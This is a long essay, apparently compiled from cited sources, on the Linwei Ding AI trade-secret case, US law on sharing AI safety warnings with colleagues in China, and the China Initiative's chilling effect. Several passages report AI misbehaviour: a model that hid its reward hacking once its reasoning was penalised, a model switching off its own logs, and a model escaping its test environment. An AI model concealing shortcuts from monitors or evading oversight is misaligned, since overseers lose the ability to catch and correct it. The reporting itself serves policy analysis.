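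The trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told jurors that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "You can be a bad employee," she said. "That is not a crime." She said Ding had kept notes to remember his own work and, like many Silicon Valley engineers, had planned a company before leaving his job.

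The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, which the law defines partly by the owner's efforts to protect them. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in published patents. One item marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. An expert witness for Ding thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents.

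Prosecutors replied that Ding had uploaded more documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. Their experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports. The fake reference and the borrowed badge supported their claim that he knew he was doing wrong. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The Senate testimony in April that a Google engineer had used stolen secrets to build a company therefore went further than the evidence at trial.

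Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, told the jury that Ding's crime was to take technology that belonged to Google, build a business on it and offer to help a foreign government build the same thing. Boome said it was not a crime to leave Google for a start-up in China, or "to want to help China succeed". On 29 January, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

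### Why the judge set aside the espionage convictions

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that on 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The espionage counts were harder to defend, because Ding copied the files and approached the state at different times.

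| Period | Copying | Dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600 documents | Talks to Rongshu and accepts its job offer |
| Early 2023 to April | Uploads more documents | Plans Zhisuan and approaches private investors |
| September–December 2023 | Downloads the same files to his own computer | Approaches state-linked organisations and applies to the talent programme |

Chhabria thought that Ding had finished stealing the secrets by the spring of 2023, and that prosecutors therefore had to prove he already meant to benefit the Chinese government by then. Boome argued that a reasonable jury could infer that intent from what Ding did in the autumn. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May.

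Prosecutors also pointed to the December downloads, which came after the contacts with the state. But Ding was only moving files he had already stolen, and Chhabria doubted that this was a second theft. In June, Chhabria added that prosecutors had never presented it to the jury as one, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Another prosecutor answered that the uploads and downloads were different means of committing the same crime.

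On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He wrote in his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had only formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The lawyers Adams and Brown note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent as much as the timing does.

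The ruling depends heavily on the order of these events. Prosecutors would have had a stronger case if Ding had copied the files in November 2023, while he was courting state-owned companies.

### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Miller writes for a specialist legal news service and attributes the figure to the judge, so $2,500 is perhaps more likely.

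The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 20 October. Since a jury has already found Ding guilty of espionage, an appeals court could restore those verdicts without a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is also appealing against his conviction.

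On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in the company. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Researchers in America who know founders of other MiraclePlus start-ups may now want legal advice before discussing work with them.

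### What the case means for someone with a warning

The case did not concern AI safety. The 105 documents described chips, network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and Ding wanted them for a business. The courts have therefore not ruled in this case on whether an engineer may tell a friend that a model has switched off its own logs. That remark would not reveal the kind of information Ding took. But a full account of how to reproduce the failure might include details of the training system, and then the arguments over what counts as a trade secret would matter.

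Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, said of Google's confidentiality system that "no one seemed to know what the system was", but the jury still convicted Ding. An engineer who wanted to follow the rules at a company with similar labeling practices could not safely assume that an unlabeled document was shareable, and might decide to share nothing.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because prosecutors used Ding's concealment to show that he knew he was stealing. A researcher who gives a private warning may also hide it from an employer, perhaps by using an encrypted app. The motive would be different, but an investigator would begin with the same kind of evidence. In Ding's case, that evidence included translated WeChat messages with business partners. The Wire China also quotes an exchange in which a part-time employee compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist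 who left America for China in the 1950s, and Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here."

Google did not notice the copying for a year and a half, which suggests that company monitoring would rarely catch a spoken warning. If the case stops such warnings, it will be mainly because researchers fear what might happen to them.

Officials intended the case to influence behaviour. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), US attorney Craig Missakian said the jury had delivered "a clear message" that theft of valuable technology would not go unpunished. In the same statement, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington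 research institute, called for more such prosecutions in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

The conviction may well deter some thieves by showing that an engineer who copies files can go to prison, but the theft counts alone would have shown that. By calling the case espionage, officials also told Chinese-born engineers that the government might see a commercial theft as work for Beijing. The Justice Department's announcement quotes four officials, and none repeats Boome's assurance that starting a company in China or wishing the country well is legal. Headlines such as Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) also described the theft as done for China.

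The reversal may reassure researchers who hear about it, because Chhabria required proof of what Ding intended at the time of the theft. But by then Ding had spent 18 months facing espionage charges that carried up to 15 years each. Even a researcher confident of eventual acquittal might not risk going through that to warn a friend.

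## What American law lets a researcher tell a colleague in China

No American statute specifically forbids an engineer from telling a friend in China that an AI system has behaved dangerously, and none protects an engineer who does. General laws on trade secrets and exports apply instead, along with the engineer's confidentiality agreement with their employer. Their effect depends mainly on how much the message reveals and who employs the friend. Congress wrote these laws to stop theft and the spread of weapons technology, and courts have little if any experience applying them to safety warnings. Some of this section's conclusions are therefore predictions, and none is legal advice.

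### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

The two crimes in the Ding case come from neighbouring sections of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Both cover anyone who knowingly steals, copies, sends or communicates a trade secret without authorisation, or attempts or conspires to do so, but they differ in what the person must intend.

| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
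|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The person intends someone other than the owner to gain economically | The person intends or knows that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent will benefit |
| Harm to the owner | The person intends it or knows it will happen | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
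| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Neither crime is possible unless the information is a trade secret, so many vague warnings are not covered. Ding's idea that confidentiality rules do not cover knowledge is unsafe as a general rule, because a person can reveal a trade secret from memory. Courts do let employees take their general skill and experience with them when they leave. An engineer can tell a friend that models often exploit badly designed rewards, but reciting an employer's unpublished training settings is much riskier.

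A safety motive gives limited help to a defendant charged with trade-secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the sender meant someone else to gain economically, and an engineer who wants to prevent an accident may have no such aim. Good intentions are a weaker defence on the question of harm to the owner. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Five*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government does not have to prove malice, only that the sender knew the disclosure would injure the company.

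The same motive gives less protection against an espionage charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains that the charge requires only an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities, which include companies the government controls. Suppose an engineer gives a friend at a state-run laboratory a secret training method so that Chinese regulators can act on the danger. The engineer hopes to protect the public but also intends to help a foreign government. Warning a private start-up carries less risk of this charge, although the state laboratory may be better placed to alert the authorities. The Ding ruling on the timing of intent is somewhat reassuring.

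The friend also takes a risk, because receiving a trade secret is a crime if the recipient knows that the sender had no right to share it. American prosecutors can bring charges over conduct abroad if the offender is a United States national or if someone took a step toward the crime in the United States, such as typing the message in California. A cautious friend might therefore prefer not to hear the details, even when they would make the warning easier to check.

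### The exception for officials and lawyers

In 2016, Congress added an immunity for people who reveal trade secrets in order to report wrongdoing. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code lets them disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. It protects both employees and contractors from criminal charges and lawsuits under trade-secret law.

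The immunity covers disclosures to American officials and lawyers, so it usually would not protect a researcher who tells a friend in Beijing. Even an engineer who goes to an American official may not be protected, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The immunity also does not protect someone who obtained the information by breaking into a computer system.

Employers' confidentiality agreements must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee but cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who reads the agreement should therefore find at least one party to whom they can lawfully disclose a secret.

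### Export controls and deemed exports

Export law can apply to a conversation even when no trade secret is involved. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system of controls. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending technology out of the United States in any manner is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Spoken and written exchanges both count as releases under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*.

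An engineer in San Francisco who describes a technology by phone to a friend in Beijing is making an ordinary export, whatever passport the friend holds. The same conversation is a deemed export to the friend's country of nationality if it takes place while the friend is visiting San Francisco. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. A Chinese-born colleague with a green card can therefore hear the description in California without a licence, but may need one to repeat it on a trip to Beijing.

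Most exports do not need a licence. The department requires one for listed technologies, certain military and weapons uses, and certain recipients. The list includes know-how about advanced chips but has mostly left out general know-how about training language models. The friend's employer can matter as much as the subject. An exporter generally needs a licence to send technology to companies on the department's Entity List, such as Megvii, even if other Chinese firms could receive it without one. The department can also impose new requirements by letter, as it briefly did for two Anthropic models in June 2026.

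A safety warning may contain controlled information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's answers can count as controlled technology, for example when staff test whether the model can help make a biological weapon. Telling a colleague that a model failed such a test probably reveals nothing controlled, but sending the answers might. Chinese nationals have no licence exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries, and American policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data.

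A wilful violation of the Commerce Department's export rules carries up to 20 years in prison. The department can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, so an engineer who misjudged the rules could still be fined.

Two exclusions protect much of the ordinary contact between scientists. Sections 734.7 and 734.8, as listed in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 734*, exclude most published information and the results of fundamental research from these controls. Information counts as published once anyone can obtain it without restriction, for instance on a website or at an open conference. The exclusion for published information also covers a manuscript that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author intending to publish it. Fundamental research means work whose results researchers ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. Many university projects qualify, but a company's confidential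 experiments usually do not.

An engineer could therefore need a licence to tell a friend something that the export rules would not cover if it were public. Trade-secret law and the confidentiality agreement would still apply if the engineer posted an employer's secrets online.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement usually covers far more than trade secrets. It may extend to anything the company has not made public, including the fact that a training run failed. An employee who breaks it can be fired and sued, but a breach of contract is not in itself a crime.

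When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Senator Chuck Grassley has since cited such agreements as a reason for new whistleblower protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

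### Whom a whistleblower may tell

Whistleblower laws override some of these agreements, but only for disclosures to particular people. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, is the most specific law for AI companies and supplements an older state law that protects employees who report violations. The table also includes the leading federal bill.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
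|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues able to investigate or correct the problem |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers | The attorney general, a federal authority, people with authority over the employee, and similarly responsible colleagues able to investigate or correct the problem |
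| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse in security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues able to act on the problem |

None of these would protect an engineer who warned a friend at a Chinese company, because each covers only reports to American authorities or to people inside the employer's own company. They would not protect a warning to an engineer at another American laboratory either.

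SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An engineer who has just noticed a strange behaviour may be unable to judge whether it could meet any of these conditions.

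Other parts of SB 53 are broader and let any employee report that a company has broken the law's disclosure rules, for instance by concealing a critical safety incident. Such incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. In the invented example of the model that switches off its own logs, the company might have to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it didn't, an employee could report a suspected violation of law, and the federal trade-secret immunity could also apply.

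The law bans contracts that prevent these disclosures (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*). It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as one of the federal authorities who can receive them, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Even a protected employee may get little from state officials, who can fine a company no more than $10,000 for each act of retaliation, but the employee can also sue.

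Federal law has no equivalent. Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them.

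They illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and told the government. The bill would help, because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken.

But the bill could also make private warnings riskier. In the Senate text, a reportable security lapse includes any failure that could let a "foreign entity" acquire advanced AI technology. The bill might therefore protect an employee who reported a colleague for including training details in a warning to Beijing, but not the colleague.

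### Google's finding at each level of detail

A finding that Google published in October 2026, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, shows how these rules would apply to a real case. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

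During a small training run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Staff who relied on the reasoning to catch cheating could have thought the model was improving.

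Suppose a Google employee had told a friend about this a month before publication. The friend worked for a private Chinese company that was not on the Entity List, and the employee wanted only to prevent the same mistake.

| Level of detail | What the employee might have said | Trade-secret crime | Export licence | Breach of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That something went wrong | "One of our training runs has a worrying fault." | Very unlikely | Not needed | Possible |
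| What kind of failure it was | "The model still takes shortcuts but has stopped mentioning them." | Unlikely | Almost certainly not needed | Likely |
| Under what conditions it occurs | "Our penalty for shortcuts was affecting its written reasoning." | Uncertain | Probably not needed | Very likely |
| How to reproduce or fix it | The training code and settings, the test for hidden shortcuts, and the change that stopped them | A serious risk | Depends on the code and settings | Almost certain |

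The first remark contains nothing a competitor could use. The second describes an effect that OpenAI reported in its own models in March 2025, and a company cannot claim that something already known in the field is its secret. Google could still object to an employee revealing that its own model had the problem.

The third remark is the hardest to judge. It reveals a little about how Google trains its models, and Google could argue that knowing about an expensive mistake has commercial value. Prosecutors would also have to show that the employee meant the Chinese company to profit and knew the disclosure would hurt Google. A message such as "check whether your penalty affects the reasoning" would suggest a safety motive. If the employee knew that Google planned to publish the finding, it would be even harder to prove that they expected an early warning to hurt Google. A criminal conviction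 seems unlikely, but a lawyer could not rule out an investigation.

At the fourth level, the answer depends on what the employee sends. The repair may be as simple as "hide the reasoning from the system that scores the model", which reveals hardly more than the third remark. Google's training code is far more sensitive because it could help a competitor build models as well as repair them, and copying it would look much like what Ding did. The percentages would help the friend judge how serious the problem was without revealing how to train a model.

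These answers could change depending on where the friend worked. If the friend's employer were on the Entity List, the employee might need a licence for the third and fourth levels even if the information was not otherwise controlled. If the friend worked for a state-controlled laboratory, prosecutors could consider an espionage charge over anything that qualified as a trade secret. After 13 October the employee could have sent the friend a link to the report, since neither trade-secret law nor the export rules stop anyone from sharing what Google has published, but publication would not excuse an earlier disclosure.

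### Crimes, firing offences and lawful contact

Most private warnings that contain no code or detailed instructions would probably be more likely to get the sender fired than imprisoned. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an employee may struggle to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

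The risk of criminal charges rises sharply when someone copies files, sends controlled technology without a licence or offers an employer's methods to a competitor. Concealment adds to the risk, as it did for Ding, although using an encrypted app is legal in itself.

Many conversations with colleagues in China are lawful, even if they feel dangerous. An engineer at an American company can discuss a published paper with a former classmate at Moonshot, explain why its method might fail, or recommend a public safety test. Professors can usually go further and share unpublished results that they are free to publish and that no sponsor or company has restricted. A Chinese employer or an old friendship does not make these conversations illegal. They become difficult when the engineer's opinion of a published method rests on a confidential experiment. The engineer may reveal almost nothing by saying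 "I would be careful with that," but would disclose a result by saying "we tried it and it failed."

### Lawful ways to pass on a warning

The simplest lawful course is to persuade the employer to publish. Google announced its new model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It released the safety report 13 days later, alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The full delay was longer, because the finding came from a training run Google had already carried out. Publication reaches every Chinese laboratory at once, including those where no American researcher has a friend. But the company chooses the date and may leave out the conditions that other engineers most need to know.

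An employee can contact American officials the same day, although a lawyer should first check whether the law protects the disclosure. Google's finding would have fit California's law poorly, because it came from a small run outside any product and nobody had reason to expect mass casualties. A company itself must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these deadlines requires officials to tell China. The planned incident channel between the two governments still has no public timetable for passing on an alert, so a warning that reaches California officials within a day could still never reach the Chinese government.

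Reporting a danger inside the company can be slow. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, to update the person who made the report every month, and to report to the board every quarter. An engineer might wait a month for news, and the directors might not hear of the problem for three months, though managers can act sooner.

An authorised intermediary could be faster than publication and more direct than an official channel. A company might let a safety researcher it employs or a participant in Track II talks give Chinese laboratories a short description of a failure, after lawyers had removed trade secrets and controlled technology. If the company had approved in advance who could receive the message and what details it could include, it might go out in a day or two. Negotiating the first agreement could take weeks, and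 the company could refuse.

The intermediary needs that permission wherever they live. A Google engineer cannot avoid the rules by telling a friend in Toronto and asking the friend to contact Beijing. Telling the friend is itself a disclosure, and American export law can still apply when controlled technology goes from Canada to China. A lawyer can help the engineer find a lawful route but cannot disclose the employer's secrets either.

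## How American investigations have changed scientists' behaviour

A researcher can lose years of work to an investigation even if it finds no crime. Colleagues who see this may give up lawful contact with China, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best evidence of this effect comes from the China Initiative, a programme the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. The department also prosecuted academics under the programme.

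### The aims and cases of the China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. According to the Department of Justice (2020), about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures, which cover only the cases prosecutors brought, suggest that China was behind much of the espionage the department found, but not that a given Chinese scientist was likely to be a spy.

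Prosecutors grouped very different cases under one name. Some involved hacking or stolen trade secrets, while others involved "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had applied for American public money without declaring a post or grant in China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scientific Isolation?* that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law later used against Linwei Ding. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academics were openly investigated and that prosecutors charged some two dozen of them.

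MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because some defendants were hackers or officials in China, out of reach of American courts.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018, when its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 these inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). About 90 per cent of the known cases concerned money from China or activities there. Some of the scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but few faced criminal investigation, so a scientist could lose either without a chance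 to answer the accusation in court.

### The thefts that defenders cite

Supporters of the programme can point to real thefts. *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020), a list from Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, includes the theft of secrets from General Electric and the charge that Huawei offered bonuses to staff who stole confidential information from other companies. Some entries were only accusations at the time, including charges against a Chinese state-owned company over American memory-chip designs. A judge acquitted that company in 2024.

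Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) highlights the conviction of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who wanted aircraft-engine technology. Xu's operation invited a GE engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, paid the expenses, and later asked for technical information. The case gives security officials good reason to worry about academic contact, since the operation began with the kind of invitation that scientists routinely receive.

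Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, however, found little evidence that the illegal activity the programme uncovered justified the expense and distress, and very little evidence that trade secrets had gone to China (*The China Initiative must end*, Thorp, 2022). He was writing mainly about research, while many of the best-documented thefts took place at companies.

Cole Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, wants the government to pay more attention to companies. Donovan (2026) argues in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that current rules concentrate on universities even though most sensitive technology comes from the private sector. This approach would probably ease the pressure on professors, but engineers at AI companies could face more scrutiny.

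### The collapsed cases against academics

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, was the first academic charged under the China Initiative to stand trial, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Prosecutors accused Hu of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded his research. The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021, and a judge acquitted him that September.

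Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 14 January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge before the case went to trial. "I will never be the same Gang Chen again," he said, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022). The case led scientists to found the Asian American Scholar Forum, which advises and campaigns for researchers in the same position.

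Some academic cases succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his links to a Chinese university. Prosecutors did not charge him with spying. Donovan writes that prosecutors found it hard to prove in court that people who concealed such links were also spying.

### The programme's end and the attempts to revive it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, closed the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that national security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one name had given people the impression that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China. He also acknowledged that prosecutions over grants could create a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

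Olsen said his division would supervise cases against academics more closely and weigh the evidence of intent and the connection to national or economic security before deciding whether to prosecute. Scientists who voluntarily corrected omissions in their disclosures would be less likely to face charges. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the director of the NIH acknowledged that its measures had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to repair the relationship.

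In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative. The plan called for an office devoted to "countering espionage and influence efforts against American businesses, research institutions, and academia", according to Chu and Hirono, two Democratic legislators who opposed it. Republican congressman Tom Cole defended the plan as necessary to stop technology theft, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. After 82 groups backed a letter of protest, legislators removed the text. The Asian American Scholar Forum welcomed the decision on 8 January in *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal* (2026).

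### The investigations of 2026

Lawyers who defend scientists say scrutiny has returned. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told an online panel in June that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Fisher described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations, most of which had not led to charges. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes, and officers had stopped some clients at the border. Samson (2026) also describes the panel, in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. The size of the increase is unclear because Fisher sees only scientists who need a lawyer and has not published a count.

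Fisher also said that the government was relying less on prosecutions and more on civil suits, visa revocations and border questioning, which he called quieter but more effective. The remark appears in *重启“中国行动计划”？美国终将作茧自缚* (2026), a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. If he is right, counting court cases would miss most of the pressure on scientists.

Several recent cases concern biology. Federal agents arrested a Chinese researcher from Indiana University at a Chicago airport on a charge of smuggling *E. coli* DNA. FBI director Kash Patel justified such enforcement by calling the smuggling a threat to the economy and food supply. Science and Technology Daily replies that the DNA was ordinary laboratory material, and reports that a prosecutor in a Michigan smuggling case told the court there was no evidence of malice. But a rule on importing biological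 material can serve a purpose even when the person who breaks it means no harm.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan* (2026) reports that five Chinese researchers at the university have been prosecuted. It also reports that Danhao Wang, a Chinese semiconductor researcher there, died in March, shortly after being questioned by federal officers. Colleagues almost certainly connected the two events, although the timing does not show that the questioning caused the death.

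Miller (2026), in *Pentagon threatens funding for 30 universities over ties to China*, reports that in August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, mainly with Chinese institutions, or lose all federal funding. Donovan writes that administrators who are unsure what the rules allow often choose the most cautious course. A professor might then lose a lawful project because a university lawyer was cautious, even if the FBI never contacted the professor.

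### What scientists say they fear

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the programme was ending. Forty-two per cent were afraid of conducting research, and 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Fifty-one per cent felt unsafe and 21 per cent were unsure; news reports often give the combined figure, 72 per cent, as the share who did not feel safe.

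Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful. Their odds of reporting fear of conducting research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists, after controlling for rank, sex, region and type of university. Eighty per cent of those who answered a separate question said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3 per cent said it still did.

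The Asian American Scholar Forum distributed the questionnaire through its members and through professional associations, so people already worried about investigations were more likely to take part. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues warn that both biases would exaggerate the harm. But two earlier surveys gave similar results on safety. In a University of Michigan survey of 295 Asian and Chinese faculty members at five universities, 59 per cent did not feel safe. In one by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, 51 per cent of the Chinese scientists feared surveillance by the American government.

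The Arizona survey had 1,949 respondents from leading American universities, about half of whom did not have Chinese names. Aghion and colleagues report that 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason, given by 61 per cent of this group, was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. That suggests roughly one in ten of those with recent China research withdrew for this reason, a much smaller share than said they were afraid. This estimate is rough, because only 6.8 per cent of the scientists contacted replied.

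These surveys covered universities, and Xie and colleagues removed the few responses from people in industry, so the engineers most likely to know of a failure in an unreleased AI model are missing. Donovan cites more recent surveys in which as many as 75 per cent of scientists were looking for opportunities abroad, but these are no more relevant because they concern the whole scientific community at a time of deep cuts to research funding.

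### Departures from the United States

The same researchers used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in America and later gave a foreign address. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the version published in PNAS in 2023, counts 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and increased by 75 per cent after the programme began. In 2021, 67 per cent of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 per cent in 2010.

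But departures were already rising quickly. The 2022 version of the study counted only moves to China and found 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves therefore grew by 49 per cent in the three years before the programme took effect and by 40 per cent in the three years after. Better salaries and laboratories in China could explain much of this trend, although the pandemic may have held back some moves in 2020 and 2021.

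A computer scientist's move from the United States to China could even help warnings get through, because former colleagues gain a contact there. Whether they stay in touch depends partly on why the scientist left. After Song-Chun Zhu announced his return to China, an article that spread widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people home.

### Joint papers and citations

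Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the NIH inquiries from everything else that happened to scientists after 2018. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the inquiries, provided the two would otherwise have followed similar paths.

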